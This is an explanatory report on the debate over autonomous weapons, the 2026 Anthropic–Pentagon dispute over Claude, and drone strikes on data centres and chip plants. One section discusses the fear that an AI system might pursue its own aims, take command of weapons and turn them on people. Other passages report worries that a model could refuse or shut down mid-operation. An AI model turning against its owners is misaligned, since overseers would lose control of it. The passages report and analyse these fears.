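The Ukrainian case for autonomy starts with the vulnerability of a drone's radio link to jamming. A piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands over this link, and a jammer drowns out both with noise. The link is often weakest in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes closest to the enemy's jammers. Software that can finish the attack without a pilot allows the drone to continue when the link fails. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

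Critics reply that the pilot can often mark the target before the link fails and let the drone home in on it. Most critics accept this method, which is only semi-autonomous. Some armies also guide drones through a thin fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, although it limits the drone's range and can snag.

How much full autonomy adds to homing software depends on when the jamming starts. Suppose jamming defeats 60 of every 100 drones. If pilots had already marked a target for 50 of those drones, homing software would rescue 50, and full autonomy would rescue only ten more. If pilots had marked a target for just ten, full autonomy would rescue another 50. Long flights over heavily jammed ground are likely to be closer to the second case.

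Supporters of autonomous weapons who argue that people react too slowly usually cite missile defence. In an interview with the technology publication Pirate Wires, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to act. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 150 kilometres in that time. A person could approve a general defence plan in 90 seconds but couldn't pick an interceptor for each of fifty missiles.

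Few critics object to using autonomous weapons against missiles, since nobody is aboard them. They disagree with the Pentagon when it extends the argument to attack. If one side's drones fire within a second and the other side's wait ten seconds for permission, the slower side may lose them all. That could well be true when two swarms meet, but it is much less plausible when the target is a bridge or a barracks, which will still be there in ten minutes. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that, according to Michael, the military is developing procedures that would allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk, which suggests the Pentagon sees this difference too.

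### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could eventually behave better than soldiers. He cites a 2006 US Army medical survey of American troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. Arkin argues that a robot wouldn't panic or seek revenge, and that it could hold fire until its target is confirmed because it has no life to protect. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack the rules don't allow. He doesn't think the technology is ready, and he has supported a moratorium until it is.

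Some combat veterans draw a different conclusion from soldiers' mistakes than Arkin does. Ramos (2026) begins *We Shot the Wrong People* with a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 and argues for human judgement.

A single accuracy figure can't settle the disagreement over autonomous weapons, because the number of wrongful deaths depends on where an army uses them. For example, a drone that correctly recognises 95% of enemy fighters and mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters would misidentify more civilians in a crowded city than in a sparsely populated area.

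| Place | Fighters | Civilians | Fighters it would attack | Civilians it would attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line trenches | 900 | 100 | 855 | 2 |
| Occupied town | 10 | 990 | 9 or 10 | About 20 |

The same software would be very accurate in the trenches, but in the town two-thirds of its victims would be civilians. Soldiers face the same problem, but they can use clues the software may lack, such as what the person did a minute earlier.

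Software errors can also spread more widely than a frightened soldier's mistake. A flaw in the software of 10,000 drones can cause the same mistake everywhere until someone notices, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit it in all of them. But engineers can also correct every drone with one update, which is impossible with soldiers. Testing whether Arkin is right would require error rates for machines and soldiers in similar places, with an enemy trying to fool them both. Armed forces publish very little of this data.

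### Whom a ban would bind

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a ban would mostly restrain countries that take treaties seriously. Michael makes the same point about China. *The Republic*, an Indiana newspaper, reports that he wants to give swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy because rivals could do the same. Cheating would also be easy, because a drone's autonomous mode is harder to inspect than a missile silo and its owner could switch it on with an overnight update.

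Supporters of a ban reply that a treaty can work even if some countries break it. Syria used chemical weapons in its civil war, yet most armies have given them up. Governments also banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Both bans succeeded, but armies had found gas less useful than they once hoped and could do without blinding lasers. Landmines may be a closer comparison, because many armies still want them. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. All five had complied with the treaty, so even countries that comply with a ban may leave it when they feel threatened.

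How much a country could gain by cheating on a treaty on autonomous weapons matters more than whether any country cheats. If a country could win a war with a few thousand drones that it had secretly switched to autonomous mode, its neighbours would be foolish to rely on the treaty. They would have a fair chance of noticing, though, if it needed hundreds of thousands of drones and large exercises to practise with them.

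### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Several of these opposing arguments came up in a 2026 dispute between the US defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In July 2025 the department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was for a time the only AI model authorised for classified work. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

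In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly making some use of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, the department complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, but Michael took the questioning as a warning. He told *Fortune* that he had imagined a guardrail or refusal stopping the software in the middle of the next fight and leaving American troops at risk.

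The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused a day early. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best AI systems are not reliable enough to power them and that proper guardrails for such weapons do not exist yet. He said Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted. His objection is much narrower than that of Stop Killer Robots, and in principle better technology and oversight would remove it.

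Michael said that during the negotiations Anthropic kept offering exceptions, including one for the hypersonic barrage, and wanted the Pentagon to call each time it needed another. Anthropic reportedly called this account "patently false". Supporters of the government objected to the arrangement regardless of the exceptions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* said that a company built into military systems can't expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

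Anthropic and the Pentagon agree on more than their quarrel suggests. Amodei accepts that the military makes military decisions, and the Pentagon's own directive requires human judgement and testing. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the department is not publicly known to use Claude, or any similar model, in an autonomous weapon. The two sides mainly disagree about who decides when the technology is good enough. Both also worry about how a model would behave in battle, since Anthropic fears it would attack the wrong people and Michael fears it would refuse to help.

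After the refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite decisions.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations on 27 August, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of reasons "slim". The Pentagon remains free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop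 buying Claude*).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law about the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it stops working. Anthropic said it had no remote off-switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that its good intentions made no difference. The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

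Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The second designation stands in the meantime. Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are safe, so the rulings do little to settle the wider argument.

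The government has meanwhile gained bargaining power over other suppliers. Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, as Nguyen and Horowitz note in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine its scattered drone programmes. It should begin operating by October 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

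Congress could also set limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The law already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Whatever the merits of Anthropic's terms, a rule made by Congress would answer the complaint that a private company is deciding how the military fights.

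### The separate fear of an AI with its own aims

The arguments so far concern weapons that do roughly what their owners want or fail as other machines do. Some people also fear that an AI system would pursue its own aims and turn weapons on humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a version of this view about superintelligence, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors share some of their worry.

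Russell also worries about controlling advanced AI, but he keeps that concern separate from his campaign against autonomous weapons. A drone can kill everyone who matches a description without being self-aware, and he has complained that pictures of the Terminator make people think such weapons are science fiction. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots argue mainly from the need to protect civilians, uphold the law and keep humans in control, and these concerns would matter just as much if AI never turned against people.

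The remedies differ too. A treaty against autonomous weapons would do little to stop a superintelligence, which could break into remotely piloted drones or persuade people to act for it. And an AI that always obeyed its owner would still be dangerous if that owner were a dictator with a swarm of drones. A self-targeting drone like Russia's V2U may well kill the wrong person, but nobody seriously expects it to plot against its owners. The two fears overlap most if an army puts a general-purpose AI model in command of many weapons at once, because that model could make plans and would have the means to carry them out.

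## What the strikes of 2026 did to data centres

Supporters and critics of threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects disagree about how much damage an attack would do and how long the owner would take to recover. Before 2026 they mostly had to reason from war games and from attacks on centrifuges and power stations. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have since attacked working data centres, and Amazon and the Russian technology company Yandex have reported some of their losses. The attackers were fighting ordinary wars, so their strikes are better evidence about damage and repair than about how a frightened rival would behave in peacetime.

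### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon said in early March that the attacks had damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power, and that firefighting had caused water damage (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Local banks and payment firms that relied on Amazon lost service, and customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, a reason that concerns the war Iran was already fighting rather than the AI race.

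Amazon divides each region of its cloud into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. Customers can keep copies of their data in several zones so that a fire or flood in one doesn't stop their service. In Bahrain the damage covered several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A bank with copies in two Bahraini zones could therefore have lost both. The first reports described only one damaged site in Bahrain, so either those reports were incomplete or later events added to the damage.

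On 15 September Amazon told customers that it could not restore anything they had kept only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* notes that Amazon was still working to recover data in the other two UAE zones. Most customers had by then resumed operations in other regions. Amazon said it was replacing the equipment, but gave no reopening date and promised only an update "in the coming months".

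The customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did because Amazon had spare capacity elsewhere, but that capacity is limited. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions works with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce capacity for running AI models already is. The Gulf regions mainly sold ordinary cloud services, so their loss is poor evidence of how an attack would affect a large training run.

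### Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centres

Russia was attacking data centres in Ukraine by late September, and a Meduza headline of 28 September quotes the Russian side calling the attacks a "mandatory digital detox". The strikes disrupted the internet and television broadcasts, according to *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Ukraine had copies of critical data abroad, which limited the damage, but they couldn't keep a television station on the air if its equipment was broken.

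Ukraine answered in October with a series of strikes on Russian sites. On the night of 7–8 October its drones hit a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow. The strike started a fire, and the site stopped operating completely. It housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, which the company uses to train AI models.

A day later drones hit Yandex's data centre in Kaluga and knocked out several of the modules that make up the site, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the campus at 1.4 million square feet (130,000 square metres) and 63 megawatts. On 11 October a third strike shut down Yandex's site in the Vladimir region, which housed its other supercomputer, Galushkin.

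Ukraine then struck other companies' data centres. On 14 October it hit the data centre and AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, in Balakovo on the Volga. The site may house Russia's most powerful supercomputer, according to *Drones ucranianos atingem maior centro de dados da Rússia* (Sofia, 2026). Four days later Ukraine hit a data centre in St Petersburg that serves VKontakte, a Russian social network. *Паніка в Росії* (InternetUA, 2026) says the Nizhny Novgorod region was also hit and that the strikes affected servers linked to the Federal Tax Service. It is a weaker source because it repeats other outlets' reports under a headline about panic.

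The first three strikes left people in Russia unable to call a taxi, order food, check their email or pay through Yandex's apps. The supermarket chain Magnit, the property site CIAN and Vkusno i Tochka, which took over McDonald's Russian restaurants, also had trouble because they kept data on Yandex's machines. Arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions. The strikes also caused lasting disruption to Yandex's voice assistant and AI chatbots.

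To prepare for accidents, Yandex regularly ran drills in which engineers switched off one of its six main data centres and moved the load to the other five. The drones hit three of these data centres in four days and stopped two completely. After the third strike, Yandex put its cloud storage into emergency mode. The telecoms analyst Eldar Murtazin took this to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity.

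Amazon's zones and Yandex's drills both rest on the assumption that serious failures are rare and independent. If six sites each have an independent 1% chance of a serious accident in any year, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 50,000. Few companies would pay to prepare for that. But an enemy who can hit one site can usually hit others, so this calculation doesn't apply to attacks. On the day of the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to class drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control, for which it accepts no liability.

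It isn't clear why Russian air defences failed near the sites. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia has too few defences to cover such a big country.

### How smoke and water ruin equipment the blast missed

A drone's warhead destroys a small part of a large building, but a fire can affect much more of it. Burning plastic and cable insulation give off soot and acidic gases, which travel through a building more easily than flames. Soot is mostly carbon, which conducts electricity. If it settles on a circuit board, it can connect contacts that should be separate and cause a short circuit when someone switches the board on. The gases do their damage more slowly, by corroding metal, so a server may pass its first test and fail a few weeks later.

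Water from hoses and sprinklers does similar damage, as Amazon found in the Gulf. Losing power and cooling can also stop machines that smoke and water haven't reached. In March 2021 an accidental fire at the French company OVHcloud's Strasbourg site destroyed one of its four buildings and part of a second. The other two lost power although the fire hadn't reached them. Customers who had no copies of their data elsewhere lost it permanently.

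The cooling system affects how far smoke spreads. Yandex's sites draw in outside air, filter it and blow it past the servers, which saves a lot of electricity in a cold country. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) republished interviews in which four computing specialists told the science outlet T-invariant that the fans could have carried soot to machines well away from the fire. They thought liquid cooling would protect the machines better. Yandex had begun to introduce it that summer, but the specialists doubted that it had converted every site. Engineers can clean sooty boards, though cleaning thousands could take months.

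### What Yandex has disclosed and what experts infer

Yandex has admitted that the strikes shut down sites, damaged modules and caused "critical damage" to some storage equipment. It has not published a list of what it lost. The four specialists were convinced that its computing capacity had been seriously damaged, and the article concluded that all three supercomputers had probably been harmed. Replacing their Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages.

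On 26 October, eleven days after that article, Yandex said the strikes hadn't damaged any of the supercomputers. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports that the company was installing all three at new locations. Yandex said they would go on training language models, but didn't say when it would switch them back on.

Neither account is conclusive. The specialists hadn't examined the machines and reasoned from the cooling system's design and the presence of smoke. Much depended on the condition of the filters, which they couldn't know. Yandex knows what happened, but it wants to reassure customers and investors and has a wartime reason not to tell Ukraine how well the attack worked. Its statement is also compatible with heavy losses of power supplies, cooling equipment and ordinary servers.

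The two accounts do agree that the supercomputers stopped. Yandex itself said they were still being installed on 26 October, 18 days after the strike on Sasovo and 15 days after the one on Vladimir, so the outages lasted at least that long. If the specialists are right about the soot, they could last many months. A new model that Yandex had clearly trained after October would be good evidence for the company's version.

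Yandex's actions give some indirect signs of the overall damage. The company withdrew its annual revenue forecast at the end of October, after making its cloud services free for the rest of that month. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said Yandex had quickly moved its key systems to backup sites prepared in advance, according to *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews. That may be true of the most important systems, but the ministry also had to help the company find more space. Sberbank and VKontakte have said little about their losses, so the damage to what may be Russia's most powerful supercomputer is even less certain than the damage to Yandex's.

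### Services, data and computing capacity

The strikes caused three kinds of loss, which the owners recovered from at very different speeds.

| Loss | Amazon in the Gulf (strikes from 1 March) | Yandex in Russia (strikes from 8 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday services | Most customers running in other regions by 15 September | Most services back by 11 November |
| Stored data | Bahrain and one UAE zone lost, two UAE zones still in recovery on 15 September | 97.16% accessible by 10 November, the rest lost |
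| Computing equipment | Replacement under way on 15 September, no reopening date | Supercomputers awaiting restart on 26 October, other repairs possibly until April 2027 |

Everyday services came back first because any suitable machine can run them. Yandex had restored some functions of Yandex 360, its office software, by 20 October, according to Govorit Moskva's *«Яндекс» объявил о перевозке своих суперкомпьютеров в новые места*. Most of the services that the October strikes had interrupted were running again about five weeks after the first attack, and many returned much sooner. Even two days without taking payments is a serious loss for a shop, but repairing a building takes much longer.

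Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. The 2.84% of data that could not be restored belonged to customers with no backups on the platform. Meduza estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, more than 100 times what the accidental fire in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed in 2025. That estimate applies the percentage to everything in Yandex's cloud, but The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes the percentage as a share of the data affected by the strikes, which would make the loss smaller.

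This kind of loss hurts an AI developer less than a customer without backups, because a model's files are small enough to copy elsewhere cheaply. Yandex could have lost many customers' files and still had every model it had trained. The raw text and video for training the next model take up more space, but much of it also exists elsewhere.

Computing equipment takes the longest to replace and matters most to an AI project. Experts told the business daily Kommersant that they expected Yandex to need about six months to replace its damaged equipment, and the Associated Press found that most experts predicted months or even years. These are outsiders' forecasts, and the firmest evidence comes from the Gulf, where one of the world's richest technology companies had not replaced its damaged equipment after six and a half months, although a continuing risk of attack may have slowed the work.

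### Repairs and new rules

The sites that Ukraine hit held roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times. Some of that capacity kept working, but Russia had little spare capacity to replace the rest. Kommersant's *После атак на дата-центры в России заметно вырос спрос на зарубежные мощности* (2026) reported on 9 November that customers were already using almost 90% of the country's cloud capacity.

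As a rough example, suppose a country's data centres have 100 units of space, with 90 in use, and a series of strikes removes 11 units. About 10 units of work have to move, but the surviving sites have only about 9 units free. Nearly all the work can continue, but that leaves no spare space for work displaced by the next strike.

President Putin responded on 2 November with a decree requiring private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity to keep the country's IT infrastructure running, as The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Private Data Centers to Set Aside 10% of Capacity* (2026) reports. The market is so full that some owners may have to turn away paying customers to comply. Russian law had required companies to store their data in Russia, within reach of Ukrainian drones. A presidential decree now lets selected companies use computers abroad if a government commission and the FSB,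 the security service, agree. Some have reportedly begun moving work abroad, and Kazakhstan is in particular demand.

Yandex opened new zones at undisclosed locations and made backups the default for its cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Keeping the locations secret may help for a while, but a large data centre is hard to hide from anyone who checks satellite pictures and electricity purchases.

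*Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that by late November Putin had ordered plans for new data centres in the coal regions of Kemerovo and Yakutia, both far from Ukraine, and Shadayev had suggested putting new ones in old mines. The order followed a trip Putin made in September, before the strikes on Yandex, so he may have wanted the Siberian sites even without the strikes. Reports from mid-November still described the attacks on data centres as an October wave, which suggests that no attacks on the same scale had followed by then.

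### Losing one site in ten, or the only one that matters

The percentage of capacity destroyed is a poor guide to how long an AI project will be delayed. Two hypothetical companies each have ten sites, with the same number of AI chips at every site. Both are on day 60 of a 90-day training run and send a checkpoint to another city every night. Each company then loses 10% of its chips when a missile destroys its training site.

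At the first company, all ten sites have the fast connections that a large training run needs. Its engineers take three days to clear another site of customers' work, load the previous night's checkpoint and resume training. Including the work lost since that checkpoint, the model is about four days late, and customers have slower service for longer than that.

The second company built the fast connections at only one site, because the other nine just answer customers' requests and don't need them. After a missile destroys that site, the company still has 90% of its chips but can't train a large model with them. If it needs six months to rebuild, the model is six months late, a delay about 45 times as long as the first company's from the loss of the same number of chips.

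The second company could probably cut the delay to well under six months by renting a suitable site, training a smaller model, or using a method such as DiLoCo that lets distant sites share the training. But a rented site has to be unused or have an owner willing to stop using it, and a competitor may refuse.

In October, Yandex was more like the second company. The strikes hit 11% of the country's data-centre capacity, but within four days they stopped all three of Yandex's supercomputers, which were in two buildings. Yandex did have one advantage over the invented company, because its three supercomputers work independently. A source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that they can be housed in different places, and the company says it will now separate them. If it does, an attacker will have to find and hit three buildings to stop all three supercomputers, which took two strikes in October.

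### Why Russia is a poor guide to the United States or China

Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, said the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations expects them to have minimal effect on the global race. Both could be right, because Russia was already far behind. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, admitted in July that Russia "cannot compete with the leading American language models".

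Yandex's supercomputers date from 2020 and 2021. One of them, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world when it was new and had already fallen to 101st by June 2026, before any drones came near it. Yandex said in 2021 that it had 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, which is normal for training, they would take about 230 days to do the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the next generation of Nvidia chip, would take about 28 hours. A strike on Chervonenkis therefore can't show how much the loss of a leading American or Chinese training site would matter.

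Russia would also find the chips unusually hard to replace, because Western export controls force it to rely on middlemen and smuggling. An American company can order new chips from Nvidia, rent them from another firm or take them from its own less urgent work. American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips, but China makes its own and has far more chips than Russia.

For these reasons, a strike would probably hold back an American company for less time than the Russian case suggests, but the danger may be greater in other ways. Kaluga used 63 megawatts, while the first phase of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi is due to use 1,000. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, and a company that lost them would have to wait for new chips at a time when the makers of AI memory were already selling nearly everything they could produce. It could offer more money, but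 that would take chips from other American companies.

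## What losing chip factories would do

Companies can replace the chips in a bombed data centre only if factories are still making them. Fewer than 20 factories in the world make AI chips, so they may be a more serious weakness than the data centres. However, losing the factories would take longer to have an effect, because a country that stops receiving new chips can keep using the computers it already has. Losing data centres reduces its computing capacity the same day. Which loss is worse depends on how long the factories would be out of action and how long the attacker or the victim can wait.

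### Why a factory takes years to replace

A copy of a destroyed chip factory would at first produce many faulty chips, even with identical equipment. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, and an error at any of them can ruin its chips. If each of 1,000 steps went right 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips would be usable, compared with 90% if each step went right 99.99% of the time. Engineers achieve that improvement by adjusting the machines in a particular building for months, and they would have to do this again in the new factory.

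Chips have to be made in clean rooms because a speck of dust can spoil them. The strictest standard allows ten particles of a tenth of a micrometre or more in a cubic metre of air, while an ordinary room has many millions. Chips of the 5-nanometre generation and below, which include AI processors, also need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, according to the OECD. If a war destroyed 150 of these machines, ASML, the only maker, would need about three years to replace them at its 2025 rate of 48 a year, and its other customers would get none during that time.

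On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new generation of chips, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". A company rebuilding a lost factory wouldn't have to invent the process again, so TSMC's first fab in Arizona is a better guide to how long rebuilding would take. TSMC announced that fab in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024, with help from technicians sent from Taiwan. Replacing a lost factory would take longer if a war killed or scattered those technicians.

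### Taiwan's share and the plants abroad

Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says that about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind AI needs, come from Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips at 62%, using 2024 data. The lower figure probably includes factories such as Intel's, which make advanced processors but few AI chips, so 90% is the better figure for AI.

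TSMC's main advanced projects outside Taiwan stood as follows in autumn 2026, according to the company, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

| Factory | Chips | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | In production since late 2024, still expanding output |
| Arizona, second | 3 nm | Built, with equipment going in; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
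| Arizona, third | 2 nm or below | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Arizona, fourth | Not yet public | Site preparation |
| Japan, second | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 |

Over the same few years, TSMC plans 13 new advanced and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the newest process goes to Taiwan first because the factory must work closely with the researchers who developed it. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain to move to the United States, which Taiwan's government has called "impossible", as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026). Stimson describes a more modest goal of meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips with domestic production by the end of President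 Trump's term, which would still leave most of the supply abroad.

Epoch AI estimated that AI used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the 38% outside Taiwan could in theory make more than three times as many AI chips as the industry needed then, provided that phone and PC makers gave up their share. But engineers would first have to redesign chips made for TSMC's process to suit Samsung's or Intel's, which usually takes a year or more. The chips would also need advanced packaging, which TSMC dominates and does mostly in Taiwan. At first, TSMC sent even its Arizona-made AI chips back to Taiwan for packaging. Losing the packaging plants alone could therefore stop production of most AI chips for a while.

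### Earthquakes, power cuts and a fire

Chip factories stop easily, and accidents give some idea of how long they take to restart.

| Accident | Damage | Return to full output |
|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, Japan, June 2019 | A 13-minute power cut stopped Toshiba Memory's plants | About a month |
| Austin, Texas, February 2021 | A winter storm cut power to Samsung's factory | About six weeks |
| Naka, Japan, March 2021 | Fire burned 600 square metres of a clean room owned by Renesas, which makes chips for cars | About 14 weeks |
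| Taiwan, April 2024 | A magnitude-7.2 earthquake shook TSMC's plants | Three days |

The 13-minute power cut did more harm to production than Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years. TSMC kept its power during the earthquake, and its buildings and lithography machines were undamaged, although it had to scrap some half-finished wafers. When the power fails, pumps, gas supplies and air filters stop, and engineers have to clean and check the machines one at a time before they can trust them.

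All four owners could call on outside help. Suppliers sent Renesas hundreds of workers and found it replacement machines, and the repairs took place in peacetime. Wartime repairs would probably take longer, so these times are closer to the best case than to the average.

### Ukraine's strikes on a Russian chip plant

Chip factories have also been attacked, though only ones far simpler than TSMC's. Ukraine attacked Kremniy El, a plant in the Russian city of Bryansk, at least seven times from 2022 to March 2026. On 24 January 2025 six drones damaged its workshops, power supply and warehouse, and it stopped production, according to The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). It evidently recovered, since Ukraine attacked it again with missiles on 10 March 2026. Ukraine's military said the missile attack was part of an effort to reduce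 Russia's "military-economic potential", The Moscow Times (2026) reported. Local officials confirmed at least six deaths, and the count later rose to seven.

The March attack did much more damage. Analysts who studied satellite images counted at least five hits on the main production building, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff said the plant no longer worked and that its supply of missile chips could stop for six months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months* (2026). Others expected the stoppage to last years. Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk* (2026) reported only that capacity had fallen significantly. Most of these assessments come from the Ukrainian side, and Russia has its own reasons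 to hide the damage. The General Staff's six months ran out in September, so confirmation that the plant has restarted or closed would now be much better evidence than the forecasts.

The fire at Kremniy El covered 1,000 to 1,400 square metres, roughly twice the area that burned at Renesas. Renesas returned to full output in 14 weeks, but even the most cautious Ukrainian forecast for Kremniy El was longer. Missiles do structural damage that a fire may not, but access to replacement machines could be the bigger difference. Tsybulska (2026), in *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory*, writes that the plant had German lithography equipment, which sanctions prevent Russia from replacing, and Soviet machines whose makers no longer exist. The plant may also have lost engineers who would take years to replace. Tsybulska also cites a view that a severe shock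 to the building is enough to end clean-room work, even without a direct hit. Taiwan's earthquake suggests that this view is overstated, at least for a plant built to withstand shaking.

Kremniy El mostly made 500-nanometre chips, a mid-1990s standard that is good enough to steer a missile. The Pentium Pro, an Intel processor of that generation, had 5.5 million transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, about 15,000 times as many. Russia's most advanced mass-produced chips use a 90-nanometre process, which TSMC reached in 2004.

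This makes the Russian case a poor guide to Taiwan. A TSMC fab would be far harder to rebuild, because it needs machines that only one company makes and skills that few people have. But TSMC could buy those machines legally, with help from governments that badly want its chips. Russia also smuggles in simple chips, which many factories around the world make. Taiwan's customers couldn't smuggle in enough AI chips to replace its output, because hardly anyone else makes them.

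### A war over Taiwan

An invasion could damage or disrupt the factories even if China wanted to capture them intact. Bloomberg Economics notes that many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial centres, so fighting might damage factories by accident. Cyberattacks or cut undersea cables could interrupt their utilities, and engineers might not want to go to work under bombardment.

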